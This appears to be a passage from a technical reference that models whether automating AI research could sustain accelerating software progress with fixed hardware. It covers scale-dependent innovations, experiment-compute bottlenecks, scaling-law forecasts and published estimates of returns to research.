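*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mostly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at every size. Based on published results, it puts the transformer (a 20- to 50-fold gain), mixture-of-experts designs (7- to 11-fold) and sparse attention (about 5- to 7-fold) in the first group. The second group includes rotary encoding and layer normalization, which each give a gain of about 1.7-fold, and FlashAttention, which saves time but not arithmetic. These figures are rough. The 11-fold estimate, for example, comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differ in much more than their use of experts.

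They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The efficiency gain is the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model needed. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Group | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
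| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Compute-independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Compute-independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The compute-dependent changes went from harmful to roughly neutral, which fits the theory, but neither experiment showed a benefit. Multi-query attention was also a poor test, because it is meant to save memory when a model generates text. The sparse-attention results are inconsistent. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified one, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition, but the reported gain was 0.96.

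In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. Josephson argues that these advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which would make a software intelligence explosion harder. The study's own figures for the transformer cast doubt on the claim that so much compute was needed. The original transformers took only 3.3 × 10¹⁸ and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the compute of the $270 run described earlier, and they already beat or matched the best translation systems of the time. A method's advantage can therefore grow with scale and still be large enough to notice in a small test.

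Josephson reports a similar objection from Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. The reply is that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now takes dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can use.

### Gains that shrink in larger models

The lower half of the table shows the opposite pattern. Together, the three compute-independent changes reduced the compute needed 3.48-fold in the smaller model but only 1.80-fold in one about twice its size. Sanderson and colleagues call them compute-independent because they helped at both sizes. But if the saving kept shrinking as models grew, little of it would be left in a frontier run. Two sizes are too few to tell whether that would happen.

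The optimizer comparison described earlier found the same pattern in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Data filtering may even become harmful as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering improves results when compute is scarce but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* may also have found a reversal within its small runs. The training recipe of the model NeoX beat GPT-2's between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but did worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. This could be benchmark noise, since NeoX still predicted one collection of text better.

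Gains that fade as models grow are probably more common than famous innovations suggest, because methods that fail in large models rarely become standard. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### How each pattern changes the pass-through

In the feedback-loop model, scale dependence affects e, the part of the pass-through θ that measures how much a software gain reduces the compute needed for a given kind of experiment. If A measures software efficiency in frontier runs, e is the number of efficiency doublings at the experiment's scale divided by the number at the frontier.

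A method that cuts compute by the same factor at every scale has e = 1. The next table lists e for the transformer, using the extrapolated power law and treating a run of 10²³ FLOP as the frontier.

| Size of experiment (FLOP) | Share of the frontier run | Gain over an LSTM | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 100% | 14,000× | 1 |
| 10²¹ | 1% | 2,000× | 0.80 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 290× | 0.60 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% | 43× | 0.39 |

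An experiment that uses 1% of the frontier run's compute gets only a seventh of the frontier run's efficiency gain, but that is 80% as many doublings of efficiency. The feedback is therefore much weaker for tiny experiments than for large ones. If experiments do not have to grow and e is between 0.6 and 0.8, Greenblatt's exponents imply that the returns to software research must exceed 1.1 to 1.2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate.

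Comparisons over longer periods give lower ratios of small-scale to frontier gains. According to Forethought's account of the MIT projections, efficiency rose 21,400-fold (14.4 doublings) between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold (7.3 doublings) if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ratio of doublings is about 0.5. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so leaving aside better data, progress at that scale has been much slower since the transformer was invented.

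This ratio probably understates θ on fixed hardware, since part of the gap exists only because frontier runs grew. That part should be counted in r, the returns to software research, because research alone produced less of the past progress than the usual estimates assume. Davidson makes a similar correction in published comments on a software intelligence explosion. As hardware grew, researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale, which they cannot do if hardware stops growing.

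To estimate this effect, Davidson compares two studies of image recognition. One found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while the other, which held capability fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson therefore multiplies the estimate of r by 9/16, which lowers it from about 3 to 1.7. Further adjustments for diminishing returns bring it to the median of 1.2 mentioned earlier. Reducing θ by the same ratio would count part of the slowdown twice.

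For gains that shrink with scale, e is above 1. The three changes that Sanderson and colleagues combined doubled efficiency 1.8 times in the smaller model and 0.85 times in the larger one, so e would be about 2.1 if the larger model were the frontier run. Such gains can partly offset the effect of scale-dependent innovations on e. Suppose one innovation cuts compute needs 10-fold at the frontier and 4-fold in experiments, so e is 0.60. Adding another that cuts them 1.1-fold at the frontier and 1.4-fold in experiments raises the combined e to 0.72.

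However, the extra experiments may be less useful. If a laboratory uses data filtering or an optimizer that helps only small models, its test runs need less compute but also become less like the frontier run whose results they are meant to predict.

Future innovations may not follow the past pattern. Forethought notes that each increase in compute may make new improvements possible, so if a software intelligence explosion began with much larger training runs, say 10³² FLOP instead of 10²⁷, many improvements might be available that aren't today. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho considers two ways to keep improving without larger runs, which are to find designs with much steeper scaling curves or many improvements that work at every size. He suspects both are hard, since researchers would otherwise have done so already, but thinks better data and reinforcement-learning tasks might depend less on the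 size of the training run.

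## Whether useful experiments must grow with the frontier

The main reply to Davidson's argument is that only near-frontier experiments are useful, because small runs may mislead researchers about large ones. If they do, a laboratory may learn little from tests much smaller than the model it plans to build. A near-frontier experiment is one whose size is a fixed, substantial fraction of the frontier run's, for example 1%.

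### Why better software may add no experiments

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute a year for experiments and another 100 for its frontier run. An experiment with 1% of the frontier run's compute uses 1 unit, so the laboratory can run 100 of them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the next frontier run still takes 100 units, because the laboratory uses the gain to train a more capable model. An experiment with 1% of that run's compute still uses 1 unit, so the laboratory can still run only 100.

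| Software efficiency | Experiments at 1% of the frontier run | Experiments at today's capability | Size of the latter, as a share of the frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The second column corresponds to θ = 0 and the third to θ = 1. Whitfill and Wu make the same point with a ratio. The number of near-frontier experiments is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. An efficiency gain multiplies both by the same factor, so the number of experiments doesn't change.

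A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its best model's capability constant and training each new version with less compute. Near-frontier experiments would then need less compute too. This could work for a while, since cheaper copies of an existing AI researcher are valuable, but it would delay the more capable models that the acceleration is supposed to produce.

Davidson's note for Forethought gives two answers. The first is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they might extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. The fraction has to keep shrinking, because a better forecasting method that lets researchers work at 0.3% of the frontier run instead of 1% gives only a one-time, roughly threefold increase in the number of experiments they can run. For θ to stay at 1, the fraction has to halve every time software efficiency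 doubles, so a hundredfold improvement in software would take it from 1% to 0.01%. At θ = 0.5, it would have to fall to 0.1%.

### What the past decade shows

Davidson's second answer is that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Frontier runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so these experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, but algorithmic progress has not obviously slowed.

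According to growth rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates had held for a decade, the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could run would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64.

But a researcher mainly uses one company's chips, and leading companies' stocks of chips have grown faster than the world's total. Anthropic's compute budget is growing about fourfold a year, close to the growth rate of frontier runs. The number of near-frontier experiments at a leading laboratory may therefore have changed little. In an online discussion of the note, Davidson guessed that the number had fallen only a bit, or had perhaps stayed level.

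This difference matters because research labour grew over the same period. Suppose effective labour rose tenfold, labour and experiments were equally important at the start, and ρ in the formula for research output was −0.4, the strong complementarity that Epoch AI assumed. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, research output would have risen to 2.4 times its starting level, which could have kept progress steady while ideas became harder to find. If the number fell tenfold, output would have dropped by about 60%, and a slowdown should have been visible. The historical record therefore counts against a severe bottleneck only if near-frontier experiments became much scarcer inside the leading laboratories.

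Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may have come from scaling up a few methods. If so, growing compute may also have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach's team that pre-training efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. On those estimates, more than half of the frontier rate, measured in doublings per year, would depend on runs getting larger, so discovery could have slowed considerably without much effect on the measured gain.

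Over the past decade, laboratories made progress even when near-frontier experiments were scarce relative to the world's chips. But compute grew throughout that period, so we can't tell from it whether progress would continue without that growth.

### One data set, two opposite results

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how companies' use of compute per employee responds to relative prices. This assumes that each company chooses the mix of staff and research compute that gives it the most research for its money. Their baseline equation is

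ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

with a separate constant for each company. Their second version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. This adds one term:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln(training compute)

The baseline gives the elasticity of 2.58 mentioned earlier, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The second version gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

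An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both conclusions. Suppose wages stay constant while the price of compute falls tenfold, and a company increases its research compute per employee a hundredfold. Then σ is ln(100) ÷ ln(10), or 2. Now suppose the frontier run also became a hundred times larger. A near-frontier experiment needs a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

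The contrast survives most changes to the sample.

| Data used | Observations | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price adjusted for software efficiency | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate. It did, which favours the version that includes training compute, though both could be wrong.

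The data are too weak to settle the matter. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI for some years, and from job advertisements and salary websites for the rest. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used. When they simulate such errors, the standard error of the second estimate rises from 0.18 to 0.42, and its 95% interval extends up to about 0.7, the manufacturing estimate behind ρ = −0.4.

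The largest problem is the assumed one-to-three ratio of research compute to training compute, which rests on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Holding this ratio constant means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends only on how headcounts moved with prices. The ratio's level does not affect the estimate, because a constant ratio is absorbed into the equation's constant term, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

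Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper calls their findings inconclusive and says it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as training compute grows. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by Whitfill and Cunningham, lists experiments among several possible bottlenecks and finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They consider it an open question whether experiments do.

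### What makes an experiment too small

Laboratories have practical reasons to run some large tests. One is that many ideas look good only at small scale, as Alex Paino remarked about GPT-4.5. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas made a similar point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, adding that a laboratory that does all its research on small models may drift towards methods that do not scale. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports a 2026 conversation with Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team. The team's experiments inform the people who plan the big training runs and are meant to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

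Some abilities also seem to be missing from small models, partly because of how tests are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A method that raises a weak model's success on each step from 50% to 55% raises its score from 0.1% to 0.3%, which few tests would detect. In a stronger model, a rise from 90% to 92% per step raises the score from 35% to 43%. Researchers can get around this by scoring each step or measuring the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites work that attributes sudden new abilities to scoring, as well as work that finds real jumps in ability once the loss falls below a certain level.

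Reinforcement learning has a stricter requirement, because the model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from success. Suppose a large model solves a set of problems in 20% of attempts, and a model a tenth of its size solves them in 0.1%. The large model needs five attempts per success on average, and the small one a thousand. Even if each attempt takes a tenth of the compute, the small model uses 20 times as much compute per success. Below a certain size, shrinking the model therefore increases the compute the experiment needs. Distillation can change that threshold. Researchers also know less about how to extrapolate from these experiments, because scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

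An experiment that needs a minimum capability does not necessarily need a fixed fraction of the frontier run's compute. If an ability appears at a certain loss, better software lets a laboratory reach that loss, and so study the ability, with less compute every year. The experiments have to grow only if researchers have finished with the old ability and need to study one that only the newest models have. How often this happens probably differs between fields. Work on attention kernels or optimizers can continue on old test models for years, but work on agents that carry out week-long projects needs newer models.

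### Forecasting large runs

For ordinary training, researchers can forecast the loss of a large run well from small runs. Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes one model in Delphi, an openly published series trained for this purpose. The developers fitted a scaling law to small runs and published a forecast before training the largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss.

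The developers' figure of "300× less compute" for this forecast appears to compare single runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports 81 small runs, at seven sizes from 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with equal numbers of runs at each, the whole set took about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 8% of the large run's compute. A laboratory would have enough compute to make forecasts of this quality for only a few new ideas, although it would need to run the series for its existing recipe only once.

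A small error in the loss can also correspond to a large difference in compute. *Meta Models* (2026) forecast the same seven large Delphi runs with a network that learns to correct a fitted scaling law. The last column below converts its errors into compute, using the invented scaling law from the start of this reference.

| Predicted run (FLOP) | Distance beyond the largest small run | Average error in loss | Equivalent error in compute |
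|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3× | 0.005 | About 5% |
| 10²² | 33× | 0.006 | About 8% |
| 10²³ | 333× | 0.032 | 80–90% |

By the same conversion, the 0.2% error in the developers' own forecast is worth about 8% of the compute at 10²³ FLOP. The choice of equation matters too. The usual one, from the Chinchilla study, is

loss = floor + a ÷ parameters^i + b ÷ tokens^k

with the floor, a, b, i and k estimated from the small runs. Fitted in the ordinary way, it missed the seven large runs by 0.149 on average, against 0.009 for the network. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes a more flexible equation and also reports better extrapolation than Chinchilla's.

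Extrapolation errors grow with distance because a slightly wrong exponent compounds. In the invented law, suppose researchers know the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP exactly but estimate the exponent as 0.16 instead of 0.15. Reaching the loss they predict for 10²² FLOP would then take 36% more compute than they expect, and reaching the loss they predict for 10²⁴ FLOP would take 85% more. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that the loss floor is uncertain and that a change in the training data or the optimizer can alter the curve itself.

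This last problem matters most for research. All the Delphi runs share one recipe, so the forecasts show that a laboratory can predict how a recipe it already understands will perform at larger scale. To test a new method, researchers have to predict the difference between two curves, one for the existing method and one for the new one. If the true gain at the frontier is 10% and each forecast has an independent error equivalent to 8% of compute, they could not reliably detect the gain.

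### Carrying settings and conclusions to larger models

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the number of examples in each batch. The best values can change with model size, so a good method can fail in a large model because its settings were right only for a small one. One solution is to define the settings so that the best values stay the same at every size. Another is to fit a scaling law to the best values. *ArchSpace* (2026) includes the learning rate and batch size in its scaling law for the loss. The law was fixed in advance, and its forecasts for larger runs were all within 0.5%. Their average error was 0.32%, about the same as for the runs used in the fit.

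Poor settings may also explain why small experiments have a bad reputation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested whether the results predicted those of models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of settings. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

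Using these methods, Lourie and colleagues showed that rescaling values before each step of a layer works better than rescaling them afterwards as models grow. The field had taken years to settle this question. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip, but searching over many runs uses up part of the saving. If training text grows in proportion to model size, 256 runs at 4 million parameters need about as much compute as three or four runs at 34 million.

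Lourie and colleagues recommend small models for understanding how a method behaves as it is scaled up, but are more cautious about using them for exact forecasts, because small errors compound. Their method covers only research that improves the model while the data stay the same. Research on data probably needs other techniques, so this is a serious limitation if better data account for most software progress.

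Forecasts of abilities are less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics* notes that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a coding test from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although some problems did not follow the overall trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which performance stops improving or gets worse as models grow. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They avoid this problem by relying on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but this is true only of models trained on the same data.

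### Small tests with large confirmations

These results make a pass-through of exactly zero unlikely for research on model designs, where small runs are clearly informative about large ones, but they do not show that the necessary fraction keeps falling. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4, released in 2023, spanned a factor of 1,000, and Delphi's in 2026 spanned about 300. The two forecasts are too different to show a trend, and leading labs publish little about their current methods.

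Laboratories can also test many ideas in small runs and confirm the best in larger ones. Suppose the laboratory with 100 units spends half on small tests of 0.1 units each and half on confirmations at 1% of the frontier run. It can do 500 small tests and 50 confirmations. If the small tests stay at a fixed capability, the laboratory can do 1,000 of them when software efficiency doubles, but still only 50 confirmations. If both stages matter equally and one can partly replace the other, as in the product form of the research formula, θ is 0.5.

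If every method must pass its own confirmation, θ eventually falls to zero. Suppose the laboratory runs 50 confirmations a year and one in ten succeeds today, so it adopts five methods a year. More and better small tests could raise the success rate, but even perfect tests could raise adoptions only to 50 a year. The laboratory could exceed that limit by confirming several changes in one run, but it would then have more trouble finding the cause if a run did poorly.

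## Whether the loop can sustain acceleration with fixed hardware

In the simple model, progress accelerates only if r(a + bθ) exceeds 1, so the answer depends on r, the returns to software research, as well as on the pass-through θ. Published estimates of r range from about 0.8 to 4, and most have ranges that include values both above and below 1.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can observe r directly, but researchers can infer it from two growth rates. Let gA be the yearly growth of software efficiency and gR the yearly growth of research input, both in log points, so that tripling in a year counts as 1.10. If progress has been steady, growth in research must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which means λ × gR = β × gA. Since r is λ/β,

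r = gA ÷ gR

Cunningham and colleagues use this formula in their calibration. They assume that software efficiency and research input both triple each year, which gives an r of 1.

Tadepalli collects other estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess, where program ratings provide an unusually good record of software quality. Eth and Davidson compared rates of software progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill used published papers to measure research input for language models and computer vision.

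| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
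| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly inference by language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

These values are not directly comparable. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already accounts for fixed experiment compute, so progress accelerates in their model whenever the figure is above 1. In the notation used here, it equals an r of 2.4 multiplied by a labour exponent of 0.5. Ho and Whitfill's figures do not include this adjustment. They put compute at about two thirds of research spending. If a company spends efficiently, its spending shares equal the exponents a and b, which makes the labour exponent about one third. With that exponent and a fixed number of experiments, their estimates fall to 0.63 and 0.42.

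Davidson and Houlden's figure also depends on several judgements. They start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They double this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers, then raise it to 4 to account for improvements in post-training. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute is fixed, then to 1.2 after the corrections for fixed hardware scale and diminishing returns described earlier. The cut from 4 to 3 is small because they think the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number has not risen as compute has grown.

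### What Davidson and Houlden's simulation found

Forethought's simulation begins when AI fully automates AI research. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that each system is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast. They hold all compute constant and run the simulation many times, drawing random values for the uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
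|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, with experiment compute fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra parallel labour on the pace (exponent) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. A "year of progress" includes the recent contributions of both hardware and software, which Davidson and Houlden assume were equal. With fixed hardware, three years of overall progress therefore takes six years' worth of software progress.

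Most of that speed comes from the initial jump. At the median values, the time for software to double changes with each doubling by a factor of

2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) ≈ 0.97

so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. If software progress simply stayed at 8 times its recent pace for a year, it would produce four years of overall progress without accelerating at all. The 60% result is therefore not a probability that the feedback loop sustains itself. Davidson and Houlden also give a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial jump, but this follows directly from the range they chose for the returns.

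In the simulation, better software doesn't increase the number of experiments, so θ is zero. A positive θ would not necessarily make acceleration more likely, because the estimate of r is based on past progress that already came partly from experiments that needed less compute.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In most models, enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is why Tadepalli's October 2026 model has separate requirements for capability (the share of research tasks AI can do at all) and efficiency (the work it does per unit of compute on those tasks).

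Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability improvements. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and the pace of research depends on how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to run more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

The return for efficiency is 1.07. This is the pooled rate of efficiency growth, 0.92 log points a year (2.5 times a year), divided by the growth in research staff, 0.86 log points a year (2.4 times a year).

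The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He converts longer horizons into automated work by fitting a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks, weighted by the hours they take. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Software alone would shrink the share of work that needs humans by more than two thirds a year. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

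That result depends on a few long tasks. Only 15 tasks in the sample take people more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4, which still meets the condition.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
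| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress did.

Because the model leaves out experiment compute, it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration. When Tadepalli counts experiment compute as part of research input, the estimate of that input's past growth rises from 0.86 to 1.15 log points a year, and the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to 0.80. This lower return does not yet account for hardware that has stopped growing.

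### A calibration based on capability

Cunningham and colleagues measure the capability of whole models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the common benchmark scale described earlier. They find that, with an r of 1, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is a compounded productivity gain of about 9% per point, and the paper considers the fourfold figure an overestimate. The feedback was therefore probably too weak to sustain acceleration with fixed hardware over that period, although the effect of each point appears to be growing. In a separate note, METR (2026) calls the effect of each point on productivity the most uncertain part of the model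 and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### A consistency check

The following check is this reference's own. It starts from the fact that better software made experiments cheaper in the past too, so an estimate of r from past progress must count those extra experiments as research input. Let gL be the past growth rate of research labour and gH that of experiment hardware. The number of useful experiments grew at gH + θ × gA, and research input therefore grew at

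gR = a × gL + b × (gH + θ × gA)

Setting r equal to gA ÷ gR, the condition r(a + bθ) > 1 becomes

a × gA + bθ × gA > a × gL + b × gH + bθ × gA

The term bθ × gA is on both sides, so it cancels:

**a × gA > a × gL + b × gH**

Automation changes the growth rate of labour from gL to gA, because the number of AI researchers rises with software efficiency. Fixed hardware removes the growth in experiments that came from new chips. Research therefore accelerates only if the gain in labour growth outweighs the loss of hardware growth. The pass-through from software efficiency to experiments drops out of this condition, because software reduces the compute each experiment needs both before and after automation.

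With Greenblatt's exponents (a = 0.55, b = 0.45), Tadepalli's labour growth of 0.86 and an illustrative hardware growth of 1.10 (tripling each year), the right-hand side is 0.97. If software efficiency also triples each year, the left-hand side is 0.60 and progress slows. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold growth a year, the left-hand side is 1.27 and progress accelerates.

The next table shows why θ makes no difference here. A higher pass-through lowers both the r needed for acceleration and the r implied by past progress.

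| Pass-through θ | r needed | r implied by 3 times a year | r implied by 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.13 | 2.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.15 |

Comparing an r from one row with a threshold from another can reverse the conclusion. If the compute needed per experiment falls at the full rate, the threshold for acceleration drops to 1.00, but the same historical data then imply an r of only 0.75, so progress would not accelerate. Comparing that threshold with 1.13, the r estimated from labour and hardware alone, would wrongly suggest acceleration.

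The pass-through θ does not affect how quickly growth slows or speeds up either. With λ = 1, each doubling of software slows growth by about 20% in the first case and speeds it up by about 9% in the second.

The exponents matter far more. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even rate of software progress:

gA > gL + (b ÷ a) × gH

In interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, which Davidson and Houlden cite, researchers thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That suggests a b of about 0.22.

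| Basis for the exponents | a | b | Break-even rate, times per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with researchers | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.2 |
| Greenblatt, labour more important | 0.70 | 0.30 | 3.8 |
| Greenblatt, main values | 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.8 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.1 |
| Shares of research spending | 0.33 | 0.67 | 21 |
| Greenblatt, experiments more important | 0.30 | 0.70 | 31 |

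With Greenblatt's main values, the break-even rate of software progress is 5.8 times a year. Most published rates lie between 2.5 and 20 times a year, so the existing evidence supports either answer. Tadepalli's range is less favourable to acceleration, with only about 5% of the distribution above the break-even rate.

### Where pass-through still decides the outcome

The cancellation depends on the product form of the research formula, in which extra labour always helps. If the inputs are strict complements, only the scarcer one limits research, and the result depends on which was scarcer before automation.

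If experiments were always the scarce input, past research grew at gH + θ × gA. Once hardware stops growing, only θ × gA remains. This is less than the growth that kept past progress steady, so the loop cannot sustain itself at any value of θ.

If labour was scarce before, past research grew at gL, so r is gL's share of the calculation turned over: gA ÷ gL. Automation then makes labour plentiful and experiments scarce, and lasting acceleration requires rθ > 1, or

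θ > gL ÷ gA

That means a pass-through above 0.78 if software improves threefold a year, or above 0.37 if it improves tenfold. A laboratory in this position would have had more experiment compute than its researchers could use. Laboratories presumably try to avoid that, so this case is less likely than the arithmetic alone suggests.

Between these extremes, labour and experiments could be mild complements. Past research might then have behaved much like the product form, because both inputs were growing, but automation would eventually make labour so plentiful that only experiments limit progress. Using the r implied by past research and requiring rθ > 1 gives the second row below.

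| How labour and experiments combine | At 3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Product form | Slows at any θ | Accelerates at any θ |
| Mild complements, in the long run | Needs θ above 1.6 | Needs θ above 0.76 |
| Strict complements, labour scarce before | Needs θ above 0.78 | Needs θ above 0.37 |
| Strict complements, experiments scarce before | Slows at any θ | Slows at any θ |

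With mild complements, progress at 10 times a year would accelerate at first even if θ were only 0.5, but the acceleration would not last. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict, so it is unclear which row is closest to reality.

### Assumptions behind the check

Changing some of the check's assumptions would reverse its result. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use Greenblatt's main exponents and the growth rates above.

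- **Progress was steady.** If software progress was already speeding up, perhaps because of reasoning models, gA ÷ gR understates r. If it was slowing down, the formula overstates r.

- **Staff at leading laboratories represent past research labour.** Laboratories also use ideas from outside, and research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli. Using that figure lowers the break-even rate from 5.8 to about 3 times a year. An error in the other direction is also possible, because AI tools were already adding to research labour in the most recent years.

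- **AI labour grows as fast as software efficiency.** The number of AI researchers depends on inference, which has become about 3.2 times as efficient each year. At that rate, the left-hand side is 0.64 and the condition fails, however fast training improves. But better training also makes each AI researcher more capable. Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of researchers. If so, even 3 times a year is enough, with 1.21 against 0.97.

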